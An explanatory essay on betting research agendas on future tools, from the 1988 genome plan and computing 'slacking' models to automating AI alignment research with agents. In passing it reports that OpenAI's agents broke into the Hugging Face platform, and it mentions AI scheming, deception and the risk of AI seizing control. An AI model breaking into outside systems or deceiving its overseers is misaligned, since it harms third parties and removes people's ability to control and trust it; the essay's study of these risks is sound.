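# Betting research agendas on tools that do not exist yet

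## Planning research around a tool that does not exist yet

Scientists sometimes plan research around an instrument, a computer or software that nobody has built. Such a plan is a bet, because it succeeds only if the tool arrives in time and works well enough. In the US National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), for example, a committee of biologists recommended a national programme to read all of human DNA, although "the needed capabilities do not yet exist". Human DNA is a string of about three billion chemical units called nucleotides. The longest continuous stretches anyone had read by then were 100,000 to 200,000 nucleotides long, so the committee was proposing a job at least 15,000 times as large.

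A plan of the same form now exists for alignment, the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its developers and users intend. Under this plan, AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, would do more and more of the alignment research as their abilities grow. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a leading proposal.

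### Waiting, preparing and tool-building

Until the tool exists, the people who run a programme can wait, prepare or build. Waiting means postponing the work that the tool will make cheap, as the 1988 committee did when it advised against immediately starting to sequence the entire genome. Preparing means doing the work that will make the tool useful, which for the genome included mapping where genes lie along the chromosomes. Building means paying to develop the tool, which the committee proposed to do by funding projects that might each make mapping or sequencing five to ten times more efficient.

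Waiting for the tool saves money that would have gone to slower methods, but it leaves the programme with nothing if the tool never comes. Preparing for the tool can be safer if the work is useful without it. The committee expected the gene maps to be valuable in their own right, whereas software written for a particular machine is worth little if engineers never finish the machine. Building the tool gives a programme some influence over when it arrives, but the programme may pay for something that others would have built anyway.

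Not everyone has all of these options. OpenAI makes the agents it hopes to use, and its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gave March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher that could also work on alignment. A university group that counts on the same agents has almost no influence over when they arrive or what they are good at, so it can only wait or prepare.

### What AI agents can do in December 2026

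An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text and other data to write answers, plans and code. An agent is such a model working on a long task, in which it writes a program, runs it, reads the result and decides on the next step. Alignment research deals with everyday faults, such as a model dropping a correct answer because a user disagrees, and with the more serious possibility of scheming, in which an AI system strategically pursues a hidden objective. The tool that the alignment plan needs exists only in part. Agents do their best work where a computer can check the result. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which the company's model Claude wrote in 11 days, largely by itself. By November a newer model needed only 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude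 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The record is more mixed on a laboratory's daily work. In October OpenAI's agents finished, without anyone stepping in, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) puts the March figure at 23% and adds that researchers had also changed what they delegated, which may account for part of the rise. Agents are weakest where the work calls for judgement. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design evaluations for its own research, its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met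 the institute's standard for an employee. METR (2026) thinks it unlikely, though it is unsure, that Claude Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research and development.

### Five questions about any bet on a future tool

Genome sequencing and AI alignment have little in common as subjects. Five questions make programmes as different as these comparable:

1. Was the tool's improvement measurable?
2. Was there a physical or economic reason to expect it?
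3. What did the programme do in the meantime?
4. Could anyone check the tool's output?
5. What did it cost if the tool was late?

Planners who measure a tool's doubling time, the time it takes to become twice as fast or half the price for the same work, can estimate when a job will become affordable and notice early if progress slows. For AI agents, the best-known measure is METR's time horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines it as the time a human needs for software tasks that an AI system solves with 50% probability. The latest models have reached about a working week, and Faisal gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase every year.

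That is an unusually clear trend, but the scale has problems. Fithian reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly more difficult for the AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. According to METR's own explanation of the measure, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents score substantially lower when the grading considers the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also point out in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. In their new set of tasks, most of the human times are estimates, and only a few tasks test judgement.

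Even a measured trend will continue only if its cause lasts. The cause may be physical, such as a known method with plenty of room for improvement, or economic, such as buyers outside the programme who will pay for a better tool whatever happens to the programme. The 1988 committee had reasons of both kinds. It thought the route to better sequencing methods was clear in outline, and it expected those methods to be useful in many other areas of biology and biotechnology. For AI, the causes are strong but uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. This method suits tasks whose solutions a computer can check, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing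 a new research direction. There is therefore good reason to expect agents that write experimental code but weaker reason to expect agents with good research taste, and the alignment plan eventually needs both.

A programme's interim work determines what it has left if the bet fails. It can also expose difficulties that a faster tool would not remove. The genome committee wanted pilot projects partly to learn whether repetitive stretches of DNA would make it hard to piece the fragments together. In alignment, interim work could include building tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, suggest that people choose or build the tests for a given fault, agents search for training methods that do well on them, and people then refine the most promising methods. On that view, writing a good test today is preparation for using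 such agents, because they cannot do their part without it.

Checking becomes more important as a tool gets faster, since a fast tool also produces mistakes quickly. For the genome, the committee proposed that a separate unit resequence a small fraction of each group's DNA and compare the results. In mathematics, computers can provide a similar check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in October 2026, one day after releasing them, because a sign error undermined an argument. For many of the other results, it supplied formal versions that a computer can verify.

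Much alignment research involves what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One example is deciding what a model's good behaviour in tests implies about how it will behave when it could do serious harm. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot rely on this, because a developer who wrongly believes a dangerous system is safe could release it before anyone notices the mistake. This seems to be the largest difference between the alignment plan and a bet on a sequencing machine, and better agents would not obviously reduce it.

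The harm from a tool arriving late depends on what else happens during the delay. If sequencing machines had come ten years late, biologists would have had their maps but faced a long wait. In AI, research that makes models more capable may continue in the meantime. That research usually has quick and clear measures of success, as Bowkis and colleagues observe, while alignment research often has to rely on indirect ones. Agents could therefore become good at capabilities research well before they are good at alignment research, and the systems that need aligning would arrive before the agents that could help align them. A developer can reduce this harm by slowing down. OpenAI writes that it cannot assume that safety work will keep pace, and in the summer of 2026 it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, after its agents had broken into Hugging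 Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A late tool could require a much longer pause.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models of waiting can be used to calculate the best day to start a computing job, given the job's size and the assumption that computers double in speed every two years. The answer is reliable only if speeds keep doubling at that rate, and the model provides no evidence about whether they will.

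Case histories cover what such models leave out, including budgets, rivalries and instruments that worked badly in their first years. But there are few of them, and the writers who chose them knew how each one had ended. This can make success look much more common than it is. Suppose that scientists made 100 bets on future tools and that 20 paid off. If historians wrote up 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures, a reader would find 16 successes and 8 failures, and might conclude that such bets pay off two times in three, when the true rate is one in five. In general, the selection multiplies the odds of success by the share of successes recorded divided by the share of failures recorded, which is eight in this example. Nobody knows that ratio for real research programmes. Adding more cases chosen the same way does not remove the bias.

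Knowing the outcome also affects how people explain it. Someone who knows that the Human Genome Project reached its goal will probably read the committee's advice to put off large-scale sequencing as foresight. If the machines had never improved, the same advice might look like an early sign of trouble. Two partial remedies are to read documents written before the outcome, which record what the planners expected and why, and to study failed programmes where records survive.

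With those precautions, a case history can show that something is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens. The same limit applies to the examples used by critics of the alignment plan. Bowkis and colleagues illustrate how unreliable scientific judgement can be with the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence. The example proves that a whole field can be wrong for a long time, but not how often fields go wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues add that physics corrected the error.

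Studies of technological forecasting avoid some of this selection, because a researcher can collect all the predictions in a set of old surveys or reports, including forgotten ones, and check each against what happened. But these studies typically record only whether a technology appeared by a certain date, not whether it worked well enough for a particular programme or what that programme did while it waited.

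Experiments on AI agents are the most direct evidence about the alignment plan, but they cover only the tasks that someone has tried. Chen and colleagues had agents try to reduce ten faults in small AI models, including deception and the habit of agreeing with the user, and scored every attempt on public tests. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which experienced researchers had proposed remedies. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

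*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about human ideas. Its agents had to create new benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare AI systems, and people still played a pivotal role, especially in thinking of what to build. The two findings are compatible because an agent trying to raise a score learns within the hour whether an idea has worked, but no score measures whether a new benchmark is worth having. When Chen and colleagues used an agent to train an early version of the much larger model Claude Opus 4.8, they noted that they had measured only the same ten faults and that the result does not directly apply to alignment overall.

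## When waiting for a faster tool finishes a job sooner

If computers keep getting faster, scientists can finish a large enough calculation sooner by waiting to start it on a faster machine. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) works out when this is true. The paper is partly a joke, calling the wait "slacking" and proposing two years at the beach, but its mathematics is sound and gives a simple formal model of a bet on a future tool.

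### The best time to start

Suppose a job would take N months on the best computer that a group can afford today. The job is a fixed amount of work, which most research is not. The speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months, as Moore's law then promised (the trend has since slowed), and the group has money for one computer only. If the group waits s months before buying, its machine will be 2^(s/18) times as fast as today's, so the calculation will take N·2^(−s/18) months. Counted from today, the job ends at month

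s + N·2^(−s/18).

One more month of waiting adds a month to the first term. It also shortens the calculation by about 3.9%, because (ln 2)/18 is 0.0385. The extra month is worth it as long as 3.9% of the calculation comes to more than a month, which means as long as the calculation would still take more than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months, on the machines then for sale. Gottbrath and colleagues call this the critical timescale. A group with a job shorter than 26 months should start at once. With a longer job, it should wait until a new machine could do the work in 26 months. The best wait is therefore

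26·ln(N/26) months,

and the job ends at month 26·(1 + ln(N/26)).

For a job that would take 100 months on a current computer, the best wait is about 35 months. By then a new computer is 3.85 times as fast, so the calculation takes 26 months and the job ends at about month 61. The exact wait matters little, since anything between two and four years ends the job before month 64. Very large jobs gain most from waiting, because a job ten times as big, with its own best wait, ends at about month 121, only about twice as late.

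Frenkel's *Simulations* (2012) reaches the same result by imagining two rival groups, one that starts now and one that waits for a better machine. The first group finishes first if the calculation takes less than 2.17 years, or 26 months. Frenkel also points out that better algorithms have sometimes brought larger gains than faster hardware. A chemist in the 1960s could have used Moore's law to predict today's computing speeds fairly well, but not today's methods for simulating rare events. The model leaves out such gains, which could make waiting either more attractive or impossible to plan.

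At least one astronomer took the rule as practical advice. *Computational Asteroseismology* describes a specialised parallel computer for studying stars and notes that processor speeds quadrupled soon after it was completed. The paper repeats the 26-month limit as a guide to which calculations to attempt.

### What happens if progress stops, or if the group can upgrade

The plan to wait 35 months relies on computing speed doubling nearly twice more. If speeds stop rising after month 12, when new machines are 1.59 times as fast as today's, a group that still waits until month 35 needs 63 months of computing and ends at month 98, hardly better than if it had never waited. A group that starts at month 12 ends at month 75. Slower progress harms the plan much less than a complete stop. If speeds double every 36 months instead of every 18, the job ends at month 86, but the best wait is still about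 34 months.

The assumption of a single purchase matters even more. Suppose the group starts today and moves its half-finished calculation to each new machine as it appears. By month T it has done 26·(2^(T/18) − 1) months' worth of work, measured on today's computer. It reaches 100 months' worth at month 41, 20 months earlier than under the best plan that involves waiting.

| Plan for a 100-month job | End if speeds keep doubling | End if speeds stop rising after month 12 |
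|---|---|---|
| Buy one computer now | month 100 | month 100 |
| Wait 12 months, then buy one | month 75 | month 75 |
| Wait 35 months, then buy one | month 61 | month 98 |
| Start now and keep upgrading | month 41 | month 65 |

Continual upgrading costs far more than buying one computer, but the group does not need every new model. With three computers bought 18 months apart, it would finish in under 48 months.

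Starting now and upgrading does best in both columns because the early work is never wasted. In the original model, the only reason to wait is that the first purchase takes the whole budget. Waiting is therefore better only when starting now uses up something the group cannot recover, such as a single grant, a place on a slow ship, or the chance to choose a method that nobody can change halfway through.

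A late starter won the race to solve a puzzle set in 1999. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) describes a calculation designed to take 35 years, in which a number is squared about 80 trillion times. Extra computers do not help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. According to Rivest, in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, a 1999 computer could do about 3,000 squarings a second, so it would have needed some 850 years. The 35-year estimate assumed that speeds would rise by 22% a year until 2012 and by 7.5% a year after that.

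Bernard Fabrot solved the puzzle in April 2019 after three years and three months of computing. His computer averaged roughly 780,000 squarings a second, 260 times the 1999 speed, whereas the forecast implied a gain of about 17 times by 2016. Some of the difference probably came from software, since Rivest had based the 1999 speed on a Java program. A second team used chips that it could configure for this task and needed two months, but it finished 25 days after Fabrot. A computer bought in 1999 and left running would still have had more than 800 years to go.

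### A laboratory that planned to buy late

Few laboratories have to choose one day on which to spend everything. More often they decide how much to buy each year. In 2012 Jefferson Lab, a nuclear physics laboratory in the US state of Virginia, had a cluster of about 1,000 processor cores and wanted 12,000 by March 2015. It expected the price of a core to fall from $184 in 2012 to $60 in 2015, and it compared three ways of reaching the same total:

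- Buying late, with the largest purchase in the final year, would cost $934,000.
- Spending little in 2012 and equal amounts in the next three years would cost $992,000.
- Spending $200,000 in 2012 and equal amounts after that would cost $1,056,000.

Buying late saved only 6% compared with even spending, although the price was going to fall by two-thirds. One reason is that even spending also bought about three-quarters of its new cores in the last two years, when they were cheap. The extra $58,000 also provided more cores early, with 3,792 instead of 3,000 in 2013 and 7,292 instead of 6,000 in 2014. Buying late was the better plan only if physicists had little use for the extra cores before 2015.

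The laboratory waited longer than in any of the three schedules. Philpott (2014), in *JLab Scientific Computing*, reported 1,400 cores in May 2014 and said the laboratory was putting off purchases until experiments needed them for regular running. In the meantime, it used 2,048 cores of a neighbouring cluster for a three-week rehearsal of its data analysis, in return for having lent that cluster 512 cores for theoretical physics over several months. In March 2015, the original target date, Philpott (2015), in *Theory HPC & Experimental Physics*, reported an addition of 2,500 cores, which still left the cluster at about a third of the planned size. Jefferson Lab's *Scientific Computing Allocations Process* (2016) puts the cluster at around 4,500 cores in August 2016. Newer cores do more work than older ones, so the shortfall in computing power was smaller than the shortfall in cores. Still,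 the saving from waiting depended partly on being able to borrow a neighbour's computers.

### Starships and the incentive trap

A starship cannot change engines halfway, so a crew that leaves early is committed to the engine it has. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls the resulting problem an incentive trap. Travellers who leave today may arrive to find that a later, faster ship has overtaken them, but if every generation expects this, no one leaves.

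Kennedy's example is a trip to Barnard's Star, six light-years away. In the passages that the website Centauri Dreams quotes, the journey would take 12,000 years at a speed just beyond present technology, and speeds double every 100 years. The critical time is then 100/ln 2, or 144 years, and the formula for computers gives a wait of 144·ln(12,000/144), or about 638 years. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes nearly the same answer from the original paper, 635 years of waiting and 145 of travel. If growth continues, a ship that leaves after that wait will arrive before any that leaves earlier or later. Kennedy adds that an earlier departure may be better if growth rates change, and that it would be irrational to wait for a sudden breakthrough.

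The best departure date depends heavily on how fast speeds are assumed to grow. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, collected speed records from an 1804 steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 space probe and found that speed doubled about every 15 years. At that rate, the best departure for Barnard's Star would come after about 137 years instead of 638, and there would be no point in delaying any trip that already takes less than 22 years. Heller does not claim that the trend will continue, and it would be a surprising one to rely on because it combines locomotives, aircraft and rockets in a single curve. Speeds also cannot exceed the speed of light. In Heller's main example, a journey that would take 100 years today, this limit makes the best departure about four months earlier.

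In all these models, progress continues whether or not anyone uses the current tool. A reader of Centauri Dreams questioned this assumption by describing a calculation that took a year on a $100,000 computer in 1982 and would later have taken less than two hours on a $400 one. Waiting would have saved a great deal of money, but only because other people kept buying computers, which funded the development of faster ones. If everyone had waited, progress would have stopped. The reader also learned something in 1982 by writing and testing the program. One group's decision to wait barely affects progress in computers. But starship engines have no other customers, so the people waiting may be the ones whose work would have produced the improvement.

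### The longest sensible training run

AI developers face a similar choice when they train a large model, which means running a learning program on thousands of chips for weeks or months. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) fixed the finish date and asked when a developer should start to get the most computing for its money, rather than fixing the job and looking for the earliest finish. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year, a run that starts L years before the deadline yields an amount of computing proportional to L·e^(−gL). This is largest when L = 1/g, which is again the critical time.

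The longest sensible training run depends on what else improves while the developer waits. Sevilla and colleagues put hardware growth at 0.281 a year, equivalent to a doubling every two and a half years, which on its own gives a limit of 3.6 years. Training methods improve too, and because a developer usually has to choose a method at the start, including this improvement shortens the limit to 1.2 years. Adding the growth of training budgets shortens it to six and a half months. If the developer can add new chips during the run, a growing budget is no longer a reason to delay, and the limit rises to about ten months. A developer that rents a small part of a large supply could wait until just before the deadline and then rent a great many chips for a short time, because training can be spread over many chips.

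Epoch AI, which published the original argument, later updated the limit to 8.6 months, with a range of about 6 to 14. This assumes that hardware improves 1.35-fold and training methods threefold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, collects three estimates of how fast methods improve, all between roughly threefold and fourfold a year. A fourfold rate would lower the limit to about seven months.

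Actual training runs have been much shorter. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 took 95 days in 2023, Llama 3.1 took 89 in 2024 and Grok 3 took 90 in 2025. The longest language model run in its records, which end in mid-2025, took 180 days. OpenAI Five, a game-playing system from 2019, took 296 days, which exceeds the updated limit. The prediction has held for language models, but this is weak evidence that developers reason as the model assumes, because three-month runs are too short for the limit to constrain them. The limit may start to matter soon. Training time for the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend Epoch AI expected it to reach the limit around May 2027, give or take about two years.

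The faster training methods improve, the shorter the longest sensible run becomes. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict unseen code from the company's own files. Since early 2026, their prediction error has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. More computing power also lowers the error, so training methods may not be improving seven times faster. But if they were now improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, the longest sensible run would be less than five months.

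### Deadlines, and tools that may never come

A deadline shortens the best wait if it comes before the job can be finished. Suppose the group with the 100-month job must stop at month 48 and can use a partial result. It gets the most done by starting 26 months before the deadline, at month 22 instead of month 35. It would then complete 61% of the job, compared with 48% if it starts today. If the deadline is less than 26 months away, the group should start immediately.

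With a later deadline of month 75, the group can start at any time between month 12 and about month 67, as long as speeds keep doubling. Month 12 is by far the safest start date because the group needs a computer only 1.6 times as fast as today's by then. Once it has that machine, it will meet the deadline even if no faster one ever appears.

The possibility that the tool never comes also argues for an earlier start. Let p be the probability that speeds do not rise at all. The average finishing time is then

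s + p·N + (1 − p)·N·2^(−s/18),

and the best wait becomes 26·ln((1 − p)·N/26). In effect, the group should plan as if the job were smaller by the fraction p. For the 100-month job, a 20% chance of no progress cuts the best wait from 35 months to 29, and a 50% chance cuts it to 17. Above 74%, the group should start immediately.

This calculation assumes that the group chooses its starting date in advance and sticks to it. A group that watches the market can do better by starting as soon as progress has clearly stopped. Uncertainty about how fast a tool will improve can even be a reason to wait. Sevilla and colleagues expect this uncertainty to make training runs shorter, because developers will not want to commit money to a long run when something better may appear.

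Many future tools arrive all at once or not at all, rather than improving gradually. Suppose a machine four times as fast as today's may become available at month 24, and nothing else changes. A group that waits for it will finish the 100-month job at month 49 if the machine arrives and at month 124 if it does not. On average, waiting beats starting now if the chance of arrival is above 32%. At even odds, the group that waits finishes at month 86.5 on average, so waiting looks like a good bet.

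A deadline at month 110 changes that, because the group that waits has a 50% chance of missing it, while a group that starts today is certain to meet it. A group that starts today and can move its work to the new machine at month 24 will finish at month 43 if the machine arrives and at month 100 if it does not. In both cases it finishes before the group that waited.

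## Dividing research effort between now and later

A computing job stays the same size however long a group waits to start it, but research changes as it goes. Events can make a question pointless, and a first result can show that a different question matters more. Early results also influence what people do next, so a year of work that solves nothing may still be worth doing if it redirects the next ten. And some steps must follow others, since nobody can test a theory before someone has thought of it. A research programme therefore has to decide which parts of the work to do now and which to leave for later, and cannot use the formula for the best starting date.

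### Why timing changes the value of research

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the philosopher Toby Ord, sets out the main considerations for when to work on threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The reason to delay is nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how best to tackle it. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety may find that another danger was more urgent, that ordinary AI researchers were going to solve the problem anyway, or that regulation would have achieved more. Someone who starts later makes fewer such mistakes.

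Four considerations favour early work:

- **Course setting:** If a programme is heading in the wrong direction, finding this out is worth more the sooner it happens.
- **Self-improvement:** Training, or a better-run organisation, pays off over all the years that remain.
- **Growth:** An hour spent on recruitment could lead to a hundred hours of later work, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse.
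- **Serial depth:** Some research consists of many steps that people must take one after another. Ord was least sure how much this matters, because examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

Ord guessed, without data, that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction might produce ten times as much value. He discounted early specific research partly because it might address the wrong problem and partly because later researchers would have better tools. He allowed some exceptions, such as early research to find out whether a risk is real or to earn a subject enough academic respect to attract more people. Such research is valuable mainly for its effect on later work.

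In 2014, Ord advised concentrating on direction, training and growth for about a decade, and on specific research after that. At the time, the median expert in a survey gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. The decade ended in 2024, so on Ord's schedule the balance should already have moved towards specific research. Anyone who now expects such AI before 2040 has reason to move it further.

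### Steps that must follow one another

*A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) gives much more weight to serial depth, the length of time that research takes when each step depends on the last. In its deliberately simplified example, aligning a very capable AI system takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can divide 900 of these among themselves, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that each need 25 years of consecutive work, so the whole job takes at least 25 years however many people join. If the dangerous AI system is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer makes success impossible, even if that research also completes all 900 person-years of divisible work. Soares expects work on theory and basic concepts to be the most serial, and observation of existing AI systems to be the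 easiest to divide.

A tool that only adds workers would not help with the 25-year problems, but one that speeds up each step would help a great deal, as newer machines did with the 1999 squaring puzzle. Suppose people do the first ten years of a 25-year problem now. If AI systems later take each step ten times as fast, they will finish the remaining 15 years of work in 1.5 years. They would have needed 2.5 years for the whole problem, so the early work saves one year. If they cannot speed up the steps, the early work saves ten years. Serial depth is therefore a strong reason to start early only where faster thinking does not help much, such as when researchers must wait for a long experiment or for other scientists to change their minds.

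As an alternative, one reader of Soares's post suggested that if AI improves slowly enough, people could align a system about as capable as themselves and use it to work out how to align the next one. This would probably require developers to agree not to build anything more powerful than they know how to align.

### Questions that can wait

In *Which questions can't we punt?*, Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar (2026) argue that AI strategy researchers should prioritize what people need to know before AI systems and growing public attention greatly increase research capacity, even if other questions matter more in the end. AI strategy is research on how people should handle the arrival of advanced AI, and it already has more open questions than researchers can answer. Once capacity grows, extra research done today could turn out to be worth orders of magnitude less, unless it was useful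 before then or made the AI help come sooner or work better.

Vaintrob and colleagues call this a just-in-time approach. It depends on identifying deferrable questions, meaning those that nobody needs to answer to make a decision until much more or better research labour is available. They end the early period a month or two after strategic research capacity reaches 100 times today's level, to give the new capacity time to produce something. They guess that this is five years away, with a range of about 1.5 to 15 years. They also assume that AI improves fairly continuously, so that small upheavals usually come before large ones.

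During the early period, they want researchers to study how AI is likely to develop, prepare for dangers that could come soon, find out which choices will be hard to reverse, and look for useful kinds of automation to speed up. They also include basic conceptual questions, such as which AI systems to think of as single entities. These questions may be hard to postpone, because AI systems might learn to do research with existing concepts well before they can invent good new ones, and some conceptual work may take many steps that have to be done in sequence.

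Vaintrob and colleagues would assume that a question belonging to a later stage can wait unless there is a particular reason to answer it now. This would postpone much of the work in several fields, including the alignment of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

| Field | Postpone | Do now |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Plans for aligning or governing superintelligence that assume a world otherwise like today's | Study risks from nearer systems, develop better concepts, and make AI safe enough to trust with later problems |
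| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker systems that could lead to something better |
| Coups | Direct defences against coups that only very advanced AI would make possible | Guard against nearer concentrations of power and build coalitions |
| Space | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | Some work on concepts and a limited survey of the issues |
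| Deals with AI systems | Exactly which goals would lead a misaligned system to accept a deal | Ask whether systems able to make deals will appear before people want such deals |
| AI welfare | Exactly how companies should respond to a system's reports about itself | Ask when AI systems might deserve moral consideration and which early decisions will be hard to undo |

Even for a deferrable question, they often recommend getting a first answer that takes little effort, in case they misjudged what can wait. They also accept that more and better labour will keep becoming available long after the early period ends. This resembles the incentive trap for starships, but the just-in-time rule avoids the trap because someone eventually has to make a decision that depends on the answer. The rule is less reliable where a practice becomes permanent without anyone consciously choosing it, since there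 is no obvious date by which to finish the research.

Strategy is also unusually well suited to the rule because it requires little besides thought. By contrast, a country that wants early warning of new pandemics has to build and staff laboratories, and a hundredfold increase in research capacity would speed up only part of that work.

### When help may not come

In the comments on the essay, Ord objected that nobody can be certain which topics will receive a hundred times as much work in time. If a topic does, a little early work on it adds less than 1% of what it would otherwise have added. If the topic receives no extra work, the early work keeps its full value. If the probability of the extra work is p, the early work therefore keeps on average roughly 1 − p of its value, which is about half when p is 50% and about a tenth when p is 90%.

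Halving the value of a topic often doesn't change what a particular person should work on, because the best project in one area may easily be more than twice as good as the best in another. Ord concludes that timing should affect the choice of research without ruling out whole topics. Reducing a topic's value by 90% has a much stronger effect.

The same reasoning gives a rule for dividing a whole field's effort. Suppose research has logarithmic returns, so that each doubling of the work on a topic adds the same value. The value of one more hour is then inversely proportional to the work already done. A field gets the most from its researchers when an extra hour is equally valuable on every topic, which happens when the effort on each topic is proportional to its importance multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the chance of later help. If three equally important topics have a 0%, 50% and 90% chance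 of later help, a field with 160 researchers should assign 100, 50 and 10 of them, and even the group of ten can do considerably more than produce a low-effort first answer.

Ord pointed out that this allows only for overwhelming help or none. Intermediate cases can be added by assuming logarithmic returns. An extra early hour then keeps 1/k of its value if the total work on a topic ends up k times as large as the early work. If no help, a tenfold increase and a hundredfold increase are equally likely, the hour keeps 37% of its value on average. About nine-tenths of that comes from the case with no help, so the chance of getting no help matters far more than the size of any help.

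Cotton-Barratt replied that the mathematics was right but that a simple discount could mislead. If early work pays off mainly in futures where AI help fails to arrive, researchers should plan it for those futures. Cotton-Barratt was unsure whether people might have much more influence there than elsewhere, or much less. This difference in influence could easily matter more than p. With a 90% chance of help, early work that is five times as effective in futures without help keeps half its value. With a 50% chance, work that is only a fifth as effective there keeps a tenth, which reverses the ranking a simple discount would give. Researchers can also try to make the help more likely to arrive, which is a form of tool-building. Ord agreed with both points, but thought the first was harder to apply when choosing a topic than when already working on one.

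Ord and Cotton-Barratt disagree more about how high p can be. Ord finds it hard to be more than 90% sure that a large amount of AI analysis will come in time, because outsiders may not have access to the best systems, people may need an answer early to persuade others, and AI may become good at engineering well before it is good at philosophy. Cotton-Barratt thinks greater confidence is often reasonable. For example, someone before the Industrial Revolution could have safely predicted that humanity would be much better able to think about space strategy by the time anyone went to the moon.

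That prediction was safe because a moon landing required an industrial society. Similarly, nobody can divide up galaxies without very advanced technology. It is less clear that the same reasoning applies to aligning the first very capable AI systems, which may arrive before any agents that could help align them.

The best division of effort also depends on who is dividing it. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, separates how likely a future is from how much someone can change it. For reducing the risk that AI systems seize control, it suggests that experienced researchers who can start at once have the most influence if AI research becomes fully automated by about 2027. Funders may have more influence if this happens around 2035 instead, because finding good uses for large sums of money takes time.

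*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models the funder's choice in more detail. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Each year the funder spends some money on research and some on influencing how AI develops, and saves the rest, to make a good outcome as likely as possible. In the model, savings grow and research can go out of date. If there is a clear warning that AGI is close, the funder can spend heavily just before it arrives.

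Cook and Corlouer's best guesses imply that the funder should spend between 5% and 35% of its capital each year, while it actually spends at most 3%. Both ends of that range assume that safety is hard, with the highest rate applying if AGI is likely around 2030 and the lowest if it is likely around 2050. The best schedule was generally 5 to 15% better than spending only each year's investment returns, which is a fairly modest gain. The best spending rate was higher when research was highly serial, as Ord's argument would suggest, but also when it was easy to divide up. Cook and Corlouer warn that the model deals poorly with research that the funder does not pay for, which could include a great deal of future AI research.

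### The case against leaving safety until the end

Byrnes argues in *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023) that researchers should not leave too much safety work until AGI is nearly finished. Endgame safety is the work people do in the last moments before, or even after, someone runs an AI system that could get irreversibly out of control. Some of this work is unavoidable, because nobody can check the system's code for bugs before the code exists. Researchers will also know more by then, but they will be short of time, since a less careful developer may be about to release a similar system. Hiring a hundred times as many people would not make most work go a hundred times as fast.

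New concepts can take years to develop and several more to gain acceptance. Byrnes cites evolution and plate tectonics, which were accepted slowly, apparently in part because their opponents had to die first. Early findings can also influence which kind of AI developers build, whereas near the end no alternative design could catch up. Even researchers who can reproduce a fault such as deception may not know how to fix it. They might train the system to hide the fault better, or discover too late that they need to start again with a different design.

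Some of Byrnes's points are weaker now than in 2023. He argued that people need time to build complicated software tools, but AI agents can now do some of that work in days. He also argued that a field cannot hire many people quickly without lowering its standards, but Forethought expects that once AI can do a particular job, developers will be able to employ as many equally skilled AI workers as they like. Neither change would do much to help scientists agree or to give a developer time to abandon a design.

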